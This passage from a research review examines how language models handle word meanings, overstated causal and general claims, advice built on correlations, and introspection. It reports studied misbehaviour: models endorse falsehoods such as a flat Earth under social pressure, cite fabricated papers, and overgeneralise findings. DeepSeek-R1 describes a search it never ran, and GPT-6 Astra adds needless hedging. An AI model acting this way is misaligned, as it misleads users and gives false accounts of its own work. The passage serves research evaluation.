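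GPT-4o found such disagreements in 4% of its own 250 checks and 26% of Mistral 7B's. The average across the nine models was just under 10%. The range is wide largely because the weaker models labeled more entries false overall. Across all nine, about two in five "false" verdicts apparently depended on the meaning of a word.

No human checked these classifications, and GPT-4o was judging its own reasoning as well as that of the other models. Allen and Groth acknowledge that some of the disagreements may be ordinary mistakes, and their other published example looks like one. Claude 3 Haiku rejected the entry that Mary II followed James II of England, on the grounds that she "replaced" him and did not directly succeed him. That objection seems wrong on any sensible reading of "followed by". The two-in-five figure could therefore be much too high or much too low, but the chocolate case shows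 that the problem occurs.

### One question in two languages

A language is a set of conventions, and a sentence can be true in one language while its standard translation is false in another. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, studied the phrase "knows how to", which English and Japanese speakers judge differently. In one case, somebody who has never skied learns about skiing from textbooks and videos. In another, somebody gains the ability to sing karaoke well by artificial means, without training. English speakers tend to say that only the singer knows how, and Japanese speakers tend to say that only the person who studied skiing does, though they don't seem to disagree about what either person has learned or can do.

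The researchers put these cases to four chatbots in mid-2024, five times each in fresh conversations, or ten times if the answers varied. The table gives the share of people, and the number of chatbot replies, that said the person knows how:

| | Ski, English | Ski, Japanese | Karaoke, English | Karaoke, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
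| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Copilot's answers matched each language's usage in these two cases, and in three of the four questions in a second pair about swimming and cycling. ChatGPT used the same underlying model but almost always answered "no" in both languages. The difference must come from what Microsoft and OpenAI added to that model, though neither company probably had this phrase in mind.

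Mizumoto and colleagues then told the chatbots that they had answered differently in the other language and asked for their real answer. A good reply would have explained that the English and Japanese expressions mean somewhat different things, so both answers can be right. Copilot instead described its answers as inconsistent and tried to correct them, in different ways on different occasions. Gemini kept both answers three times, all in Japanese, but its explanations were muddled. Copilot's original answers had followed each language's convention, but it could not report that a convention was involved.

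The evidence is thin, covering one concept, two languages and a handful of conversations. The follow-up question was also leading, because asking for a "real answer" implies that there is only one. A neutral question, such as "can both answers be right?", would have been a fairer test of what the models could report.

### Differences that nobody mentions

Wikidata's editors had put their entry in writing, so a model could compare its usage with theirs. But in conversation, people often use the same word in different senses without noticing. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging a program. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, a modern software library, but the lead meant an older library for the programming language Lua.

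To test whether models can detect such misunderstandings, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 300 work conversations in which two speakers appear to agree but hold different private assumptions. The tested model reads only the conversation and the speakers' public profiles, then writes multiple-choice questions. Another model, which can see the private assumptions, answers them once for each speaker. A question succeeds if the two answers differ and the difference matches a disagreement planted in the conversation. In the Torch example, "Which library should the engineer study?" would succeed.

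GPT-5.4 was the best of nine existing models, with an F1 score of 49.5%. When it had to list the disagreements directly, without writing questions, it scored 32.2%. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task reached 51.8%, which is not a statistically significant improvement.

About a quarter of the planted disagreements were definitional, with the speakers using the same term for different things. Another quarter were about standards, with the speakers sharing a goal but judging success differently. These two groups are the closest to framework-dependence. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the definitional disagreements and 67% of those about standards, slightly more than its average. The trained model found 49% and 65%.

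The low overall scores seem to come more from missing information than from a failure to understand that words can have several meanings. When GPT-5.4 could also read the speakers' private goals, assumptions and thoughts, its F1 score rose to 84.4%. A reader of the Torch conversation couldn't be sure which library the lead meant either.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models to pick the four most ambiguous expressions in a conversation and write a question about each. GPT-5.4's score fell to 9.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 39.9%, even though both picked relevant expressions about equally often. GPT-5.4 tended to offer generic senses of a word, so both speakers could choose the same option. To show that an answer depends on a definition, a model has to notice the ambiguous word and also state definitions that would lead to different answers.

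The problem also occurs in real meetings. Across 18 meetings with 43 participants, the trained model's questions exposed an average of 2.9 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced, compared with 1.9 for GPT-5.4. Of the 116 confirmed disagreements exposed by the three models used in the meetings, 18% were about definitions and 32% were about standards.

### Naming the framework behind an answer

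This benchmark uses other people's conversations, and none of these experiments required a model to say that its own answer depends on a country's law, a diagnostic manual, a unit of measurement or a moral standard. Such a test would be fairly easy to build from sets of related questions. For example, the answer to "Can a 19-year-old buy beer?" is yes in Britain and no in the United States, and a model that isn't told the country should say that it depends. A psychiatric version could ask whether Asperger's disorder is a separate diagnosis, which it was in the fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual but not in the fifth.

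Each set also needs a question whose answer stays the same, such as whether alcohol slows people's reactions. Otherwise a model could do well by adding "it depends" to every answer. The tester should accept an answer that states its assumption, such as "yes, in Britain", because a user's spelling or earlier messages may make one country much more likely.

Moral questions would be harder to score. A strict rule against lying forbids a lie that spares somebody's feelings, while weighing up the consequences might permit it. Many philosophers think that one of these standards is correct and the other mistaken, so they would regard "it depends on your moral framework" as a substantive and possibly false answer. A tester who scored it as correct would be taking a side in that dispute.

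## Causal and general claims in the headlines and summaries models write

When a model writes a headline or summary, its wording determines the type and breadth of each claim, and researchers can compare that wording with the source. The model isn't given labels to choose from or asked whether the evidence is good enough.

### Headlines for absurd correlations

In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) drew on a website that collects correlations with no plausible causal explanation, and gave three models 100 abstracts about them. One abstract linked UFO sightings in Utah to the number of US patents. Each model played a journalist who upholds honesty and wrote a catchy headline for each abstract. Three of the researchers then sorted the headlines using the four labels Yu and colleagues had applied to medical conclusions.

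Carro and colleagues soon repeated the exercise with 1,000 abstracts and added a second role, that of a senior researcher reporting the finding on a university website. The table gives the share of headlines that made a causal claim, with or without a word such as "may":

| Model | As a journalist | As a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
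| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |

They had expected the researcher's role to make the headlines more careful, but Gemini's became slightly less so.

The wording of the abstracts affected the headlines of two models. Some abstracts used causal language, and some stated that correlation does not imply causation. Claude wrote correlational headlines for 86% of the abstracts with that reminder and 72% of those with causal language. The paper gives the same figures for both roles, so one pair may be a misprint. In the researcher role, Gemini's share of correlational headlines fell from 73% to 62% when the abstract used causal language. GPT-4o mini's share in that role differed little, at 59% with the reminder and 62% with causal language.

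In the smaller study, the user sometimes told the model that an experiment had uncovered an unexpected "causal relationship". This raised GPT-4o mini's rate of causal headlines by 17% and the other models' rates by less.

These headlines are weak evidence about what the models take to be true. "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" counts as a direct causal claim, but most readers would take it as a joke, and some of the abstracts were jokes too. One was about the "shockingly electrifying relationship" between Will Smith films and electricity generation in Kosovo. The journalist's instructions in the smaller study also described the source as a "scientific experiment", which would justify a causal headline. Carro and colleagues compare their results with a 22% rate of exaggeration in human-written press releases, but those press releases were not about absurd correlations.

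Still, GPT-4o mini would presumably have answered no if asked whether a meme powers Fiji. Its causal headlines therefore suggest that a model's wording can follow the conventions of a genre even when the model could identify the claim as false. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with newer models, so the rates are for models from 2024.

### Widening a claim and strengthening it

A summary can overstate its source by applying a finding to more people or by turning an association into a cause. Suppose that researchers followed 200 stroke patients at one hospital and found that those with a fever recovered less well:

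| | Association | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| These patients | "Among the 200 patients, those with a fever recovered less well" | "Among the 200 patients, fever slowed recovery" |
| Stroke patients in general | "Stroke patients with a fever recover less well" | "Fever slows recovery from a stroke" |

The top left sentence reports the finding. The bottom left sentence widens the claim's scope, which similar results from other hospitals could justify. The top right sentence makes the claim more causal. Results from more hospitals would not support that change, because the same confounders could affect all of them. The bottom right sentence makes both changes and needs support for each.

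Conversely, a small randomized trial may show that a treatment worked for its participants but not whether it works for anyone older or sicker.

### A study of 4,900 summaries

The largest study of overstated summaries, *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), concerns scope. It covers 4,900 summaries from ten models. Peters and Chin-Yee began with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Claude 2, and in March 2025 added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Most of the summaries were of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Another 600 were of full medical articles.

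Two coders classed a text as "generalized" if at least one claim about the results was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action. The sentence "Parental warmth is protective" would be enough to make a text "generalized". The coders classed all other texts as "restricted". A third coder, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and largely agreed (kappas ranged from 0.79 to 0.95).

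The main results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it doesn't. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalized and 80 were not, so the odds were 20/80 = 0.25. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts were generalized in 65 cases and restricted in 35, giving odds of 65/35 = 1.86. The odds ratio is

1.86 / 0.25 = 7.4,

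although the share of generalized texts only rose from 20% to 65%, a little over threefold. Peters and Chin-Yee's own figure for ChatGPT-4o is about 9, from a regression that also takes account of the prompt and other conditions. For all models together it is 2.

They also compared summaries of 100 full medical articles with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalized, for example, that odds ratio would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice the experts' rate. The odds ratio varied from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure. But these experts were writing for other experts,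 and a university press office might have generalized more.

### Asking for accuracy

One of the prompts told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across models, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (an odds ratio of 1.90). The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and of the summaries of them, were generalized:

| | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
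| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in a prompt might make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They have not tested this idea. Length could also contribute, because a single generalized claim is enough to change a summary's label. Any instruction that leads a model to write more sentences may therefore raise the number of summaries labeled as generalized.

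A more specific instruction works somewhat better. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied whether models preserve the degree of certainty when they rewrite scientific findings. A shift in certainty sometimes changes the type of claim too, as when "may cause" becomes "causes". Telling models to preserve the meaning and not to invent content reduced shifts in certainty, but most of the remaining shifts made the finding sound more certain. When the prompt also told models to preserve certainty, shifts towards more and less certainty became about equally common, though around 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty.

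The two studies found different effects of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's data, whereas Belem and colleagues found more shifts in certainty at zero, mostly increases. Temperature may affect the breadth of a claim differently from its certainty, so lowering it isn't a dependable way to prevent overstatement.

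### What the generalization score measures

Generics are in the present tense by definition, and in practice the score seems to depend almost entirely on tense. For the four older models, under every prompt, the number of summaries that introduced a generalized conclusion is identical to the number that changed from past to present tense. In one example of widening, DeepSeek wrote that bariatric surgery "is associated" with less cancer, where the abstract had "was associated". The present tense does suggest a broader claim, but the difference is smaller than the word "overgeneralization" might lead a reader to expect. Some of the effect may simply be that medical journals favour the past tense and chatbots do not.

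Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted. They compared the claims with the source, and they acknowledge that generalizing from a sample is often legitimate. Utrecht University's press text about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, nevertheless reports that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. This is a stronger claim than the study's, which suggests that people also strengthen findings when they summarize research.

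Most importantly, the study does not measure how often summaries turn correlational claims into causal ones. One abstract reported that, among women who had had gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The paper lists this shift from correlation to causation only as a change of tense. Nobody has counted how many other summaries did the same, so we can't infer a rate of unwarranted causal claims from the odds ratios.

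### Older and newer models

Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o generalized more than any of the older models. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception among the newer models, generalizing in its summaries of 41 of the 100 medical abstracts, fewer than GPT-4 Turbo. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers during later training, but they cannot test this with their data.

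They describe both old and new versions of Claude as faithful because none differed significantly from the abstracts, but the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably had a real, if modest, tendency to widen claims. Claude 2 produced 19 generalized summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet widened 22 restricted abstracts and narrowed only 2 generalized ones. If widening and narrowing were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The regression result is much less decisive (p = 0.064).

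All of these models are now old. Belem and colleagues tested some from 2026, asking them to rewrite single findings as if for *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4 mini compared each rewrite with the original:

| Model | More certain than the original | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them, so newer models don't all err in the same direction. The judge's ratings matched the average human rating better than a typical person's did, but people agreed only loosely about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

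### Strong wording in the sources

Models might overstate findings because their sources do. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the text the model had just read, so this can't explain the broader claims they found in the summaries. But it could explain much of the overstatement when a model has read only a study's abstract and a user takes its answer as an account of the whole study.

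In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, read about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, on subjects such as healthcare, agronomy and electronics, the discussion made the weakest claim, and either the abstract or the conclusion made the strongest. The three sections differed little in the humanities and social science journals.

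Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, arguing that what matters is how a model reads the text. That is reasonable, but Thelwall used only one model and didn't have it write summaries. The ratings also don't separate causal claims from other strong claims. A more direct test would give a model either the abstract or the full article and compare the summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee's results suggest that full text alone would not stop a model from widening claims, since ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did so even when they had the whole article.

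Causal wording may also be spread more evenly through a paper than strong wording in general. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examines 185 claims from research into models' inner workings. The wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported in 53% of the claims in abstracts and 53% of those elsewhere, so reading past the abstract would not help readers avoid the problem in that field.

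A faithful summary can therefore repeat an unwarranted causal claim from its source. The headline experiments give some direct evidence of this copying, because Claude and Gemini wrote more causal headlines when the abstract used causal language.

Models may also widen conclusions because they interpret a generic as covering more cases than its author meant. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues suggest this explanation in *Generics in science communication*, where they found that two leading models interpreted generics differently from scientists.

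The sources that models summarize are changing too. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. AI-assisted writing is a plausible cause, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out others. If models are responsible, later models will be trained on abstracts that hedge less because of earlier ones.

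### Literature reviews and research reports

*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a review that Claude wrote from papers it had rated as relevant. The review looked competent at first but did not separate stronger studies from weaker ones very well. A reviewer who can't judge how strong a study is has little basis for choosing between "reduces" and "is associated with" when describing its findings. This was a single case, and no study from 2026 seems to have counted unwarranted causal claims across many AI-written reviews.

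*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) examines a related error that is easier to count. Zyskind asked models whether anyone had already studied a given research question. The models often described a cited paper as nearly answering the question when it differed in several core parts, such as the method or the outcome. Three models made 138 such overstatements about questions that Zyskind had changed to be well removed from published work. When asked separately to check the papers, they rejected 120 of the 138. They also accepted 230 of 245 correct claims about questions closer to published work, so they were not just rejecting everything. These claims concern what a paper covers rather than causation, but the models had again written stronger claims than they would accept when checking them.

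AI agents can make mechanistic claims when they report on their own experiments. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) had agents work with a simulated particle detector. Three of the five agents that could choose their own approach defended it with physically incorrect mechanisms.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers reviewed papers that agents had written on the same topics as the researchers' own unpublished work. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no usable signals existed. One reviewer called this "a huge leap". The other complained that the writing was "heavily hedged", so heavy hedging in one place evidently does not prevent overstatement in another.

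The task also affects whether models overstate or understate claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026), models revised 77 paragraphs from computer science papers published before ChatGPT. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%, compared with 12% and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. When asked only to polish the text, neither model added more unsupported qualifications than the original paragraphs contained.

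Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers, in a version of the task that asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Of the 18 changes that both students counted as retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and 1 was unnecessary. In one warranted case, the model withdrew the paper's explanation of a result, and the paper had never separated input length from other features of the datasets. But GPT-6 Astra had been given only the paragraph, not the rest of the paper. It may have withdrawn the explanation because the paragraph alone didn't support it, or it may withdraw most explanations when a prompt mentions reviewers. The students also judged 60 of the qualifications that GPT-6 Astra and two other models had added, and agreed that 36 of them gave a careful reader no new information.

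## Advice from correlational data, and what models say when asked to reconsider

Users also ask models what to do about a finding, and advice usually rests on a causal claim. Suppose that firms with AI tools write their reports faster. A consultant who tells a manager to buy the tools for that reason is claiming that the tools speed up report writing, even without using the word "cause". But the difference may exist because better-run firms were the first to buy the tools.

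### Scrutiny or advice

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether models mention other possible explanations for a correlation when somebody wants advice. The six scenarios are about companies adopting AI, and each includes a correlation that does not establish a cause. In one, a consulting firm's report-writing time fell by 40% after it adopted AI, but the firm may have improved its workflow at the same time. In another, companies with AI agents hold fewer meetings, but they may have bought the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.

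Each scenario has two versions, both in Japanese. The scrutiny version asks the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships" and ends with a question such as whether they show that AI improves efficiency. The advice version comes from a manager who wants help with a decision or a proposal. Four leading models of May 2026 answered each version ten times in fresh conversations, which makes 4 × 6 × 2 × 10 = 480 answers. Another model call then scored each answer from 0 to 3:

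| Score | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treats the correlation as causal | "It is effective" |
| 1 | Adds only a vague reservation | "Please consider carefully" |
| 2 | Names a specific alternative explanation | "There may be confounders" |
| 3 | Explains what a causal conclusion would require, such as a control group | "A randomized comparison is needed" |

Okumura uses the term "causal caution" for declining to infer a cause from insufficient evidence and saying why, and counts a score of 2 or 3 as keeping it. In a second experiment, the models answered the advice prompts again and then received one more message in the same conversation: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table gives the share of answers that kept causal caution:

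| Model | Scrutiny | Advice | Advice, second experiment | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

In the first experiment, 34 of the 35 answers that were cautious about causation came from the consulting-firm scenario, in which the manager asks, "How should we judge this?" The other five prompts are worded as if the company will go ahead. For example, one is a question about how to explain the benefits of AI so that an investment committee approves it. Only one of the 200 answers to these five prompts was cautious about causation.

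### Suppressed caution, or caution that nobody asked for

Okumura concludes that asking for advice suppresses a caution the models still have, probably because their training rewards helpfulness. This is what one would expect if the argument about preference training is right, but the experiment did not compare models before and after that training.

The follow-up message named no particular problem, yet the models raised confounders and reverse causation themselves, so ignorance of these problems can't explain their first answers. But "suppressed" also implies that the models would have mentioned the limits of the evidence if the manager had not wanted advice.

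In five of the six scenarios, the experiment cannot show that the models ignored weak evidence, because the prompt that presupposes action contains no statistics. A manager who asks where to start with AI agents, for example, has presented no correlation to be cautious about. Each conversation was new, so the model had not seen the figures from the scrutiny version either. Only the consulting-firm prompt repeats its figure, and nearly all the caution appeared in response to it. Okumura describes the statistical content of the two versions as identical in the main text, but prints the prompts in the appendix and explains there that the omission was deliberate.

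The scoring scale adds to the difficulty because it has no score for an answer that makes no causal claim. In one prompt, a boss has ordered a department to adopt AI, and the user wants an implementation plan. A sensible plan need not take a position on whether AI raises productivity, but the judge still had to score it, and a plan without a caveat would score low.

The scrutiny prompt and the follow-up also mention causal relationships, whereas none of the advice prompts do, so the study may mainly compare answers with and without that cue. In the consulting-firm scenario, however, both Claude models and GPT-5.5 raised specific alternative explanations in all ten answers to the advice prompt, and Gemini did so in four. This is some evidence that models don't need the cue. But this prompt differs from the other advice prompts in two ways, the figure and the open question, and we can't tell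 which mattered.

A better experiment would include the figure in every prompt and separately vary whether the question presupposes action and whether it mentions causation. It would also need some scenarios with good evidence, such as a firm that gave AI tools to a random half of its consultants, because doubt is the right response in all six of Okumura's scenarios. A neutral follow-up ("Please reconsider") would also be useful, because Geng and colleagues found that a sceptical remark with no content can make models abandon correct answers.

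The scoring seems good enough for differences this large. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models tested, scored all 480 answers. Okumura scored 50 of them without seeing the model's scores and agreed with 90% of its scores (kappa 0.79). These 50 were all advice from Opus 4.7, so nobody checked the scrutiny answers or the other models' answers, and the smaller differences between models are less certain. Okumura also limited the Claude models' answers to 1,000 tokens, which might have cut off caveats at the end of a long plan, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini apparently had no such limit and were no more cautious. A larger weakness is that the study has only six prompts of each kind, and ten answers to the same prompt are not ten separate cases. The prompts are also all about AI in business, so it's unclear whether advice on medicine or finance would show the same pattern.

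### Ranking their own causal statements

A model that gives advice has to weigh considerations for and against a causal link. In *Nuance Matters*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models judge such considerations the same way when writing them and when reading them back. They call this causal epistemic consistency.

They used 1,970 cause-and-effect pairs whose link depends on circumstances. In one pair, closer economic integration between countries widens the income gap. The link would be stronger if few countries retrained workers whose jobs had moved abroad, and weaker if governments spent the gains on poorer regions. For each pair, the model received one strengthening statement and one weakening statement, and wrote two milder and two stronger versions of each. It then had to rank all ten statements from most weakening to most strengthening.

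Cui and colleagues compared this ranking with the intended order in three respects. For strength, they used Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the intended order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the number of pairs. Five strengthening statements form ten pairs, so if eight keep their order and two are reversed, tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. For direction, they calculated how often a strengthening statement ranks above a weakening one. The last measure, clustering, is close to 1 if the two groups stay together in the ranking and falls as they mix. The table shows five of the 21 models:

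| | Strength, strengthening statements | Strength, weakening statements | Direction | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2B | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Random ranking | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

GPT-4o almost always recognised whether a statement strengthened or weakened the link, but it was far less consistent in ranking statements by how much they did so. A tau of 0.32 means that about 66% of pairs kept their intended order, compared with 50% for random ranking. Tau for all ten statements together hides this weakness. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on that measure, but a model that perfectly separated strengthening from weakening statements and ordered each group at random would average 25/45 = 0.56.

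Cui and colleagues write of the models' "striking incompetence", which fits the small models but is too harsh a description of how well the larger ones judged direction. The low scores for strength are also ambiguous, because a model may have failed to write a stronger statement when asked, or may have written one and misjudged it later. Some pairs may have no right order. No human ranked the statements, so the study measures only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and they could be consistently wrong. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones in each family usually did better, so newer models may well be more consistent.

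### Asking for the evidence

When a user who doubts a causal claim asks what supports it, the right reply is sometimes that the published studies report only an association. Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, gave eight models 17 hypotheses such as "diabetes causes renal disease". Four clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses supported and 6 unsupported. A model that answered "yes" had to provide three papers, each with a link, title, abstract and supporting quotation.

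Most of the models accepted all 11 supported hypotheses, but they also accepted at least half of the unsupported ones. Five of the eight models judged 12 hypotheses correctly, only one more than they would have by accepting every hypothesis. The prompt probably encouraged acceptance by instructing the model to imagine being a researcher trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis.

The models' evidence was much worse than their verdicts. They cited 369 papers, of which 103 existed, and 67 of those supported the hypothesis. Gemini Pro did best, with 28 real papers out of 48, while none of Mistral's 46 existed. Only nine quotations both appeared in the cited paper and supported the claim, seven of them from GPT-4o. Of the 36 real papers that did not support the hypothesis, seven reported only an association.

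These were older models, and several had no access to the literature, so the invented papers mostly reflect poor recall of references. Current models that can search should do better. The experiment found little sign that models often present an association study as causal evidence, but with so few real papers it could hardly have detected this.

The models also explained their "no" answers. Gemini Pro rejected the claim that high blood lipids lead people to get vaccinated, correctly noting that age, other illnesses and use of healthcare could explain the association. DeepSeek-R1 described searching by medical subject headings and discarding articles that showed only associations. This was a good standard, but the model apparently never carried out the search. When Ahmed and colleagues asked whether it had retrieved any documents, it answered that it had not. A model can therefore correctly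 describe how to distinguish association from causation, and present that description as an account of what it did.

### Giving up well-supported claims

Some users press a model to withdraw a claim, or to treat it as no better supported than any other, without asking for evidence. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) uses five false statements: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 5. The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026.

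The models first rejected the false statement. The researchers then applied up to 20 kinds of pressure without offering any evidence for the statement. In some messages, they appealed to friendship and trust. In others, they argued that the model only repeats patterns from training data it cannot check, and so must treat all claims as equally uncertain. In one, they demanded 50% confidence in the disputed claim because the model had already accepted 50% for another.

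Sokol and colleagues got every model to either endorse the false statement or suspend judgement. The 2025 models typically did so within three to eight turns. GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, then described ships receding into the distance instead of dipping below the horizon. Appeals to friendship failed on some of the 2026 models, but arguments about training worked. These models first conceded that their confidence merely reflects their data, then applied this concession to the particular claim.

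That second step ignores differences in what makes the claims true. The Moon landing is a historical event, known from testimony and physical evidence, so unreliable training data would be some reason to doubt it. Madrid is the capital because Spain's institutions make it so. The sum 2 + 2 = 4 follows from the definitions of the numbers and of addition, and the model can compute it directly. A model that distinguished these kinds of claim could have generated the objection that one sceptical argument does not affect them all equally.

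The published results don't show how often models made such objections. Sokol and colleagues count a model as giving in at a given turn if it did so in any of five runs, whether it endorsed the falsehood or only suspended judgement. Their results therefore show that a model can abandon even elementary arithmetic under pressure, but not how likely this is or whether models stick to arithmetic longer than to history. They excluded openly hypothetical answers, though a model could still have been playing along without saying so. None of the five claims was a contested causal one, for which some retreat might have been justified. Still, because models can give in this way, a model withdrawing "fever harms stroke patients" when a user objects is weak evidence that the claim was unwarranted.

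### Rereading or introspection

When a model explains that it meant only an association, it may just be labelling its own sentence, or it may be drawing on information about how it produced the sentence. Philosophers call the latter privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice in themselves without observing their own behaviour.

Researchers can test whether a model has access to its own state by giving a second model the same prompt and output. According to *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model with such access should describe its state better than the second model does. Some models can write a sentence and then correctly judge whether their temperature was high or low, but this isn't necessarily introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally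 reports a high temperature whatever the real setting, because it judges by the style, as an outside reader could.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) applies a similar test to models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, by comparing them with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In the experiments examined in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models' reports on themselves.

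The best evidence for privileged access comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If it raises the accuracy of the predictions from 80% to 86%, the score is

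(86 − 80)/(100 − 80) = 30%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced the model's explanation with one from a model that had made the same decision but belonged to a different family. In all five families tested, the model's own explanation was more useful, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the model's own explanation and 31.7% with the other model's. The advantage seems real but small, since the other model's explanation gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

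Even this advantage may not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses research suggesting that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most of all. A model could therefore explain its decision by judging the case again with the same habits. The explanations can also be badly wrong. GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

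Training might give models better access to their own workings, though the results conflict. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to answer questions about a model's internal workings, including which parts of the input affected its answer. Models explained themselves better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own answers and each other's. Each predicted the other's answers as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also finds no consistent advantage for a model's own reports and suggests that general ability matters at least as much.

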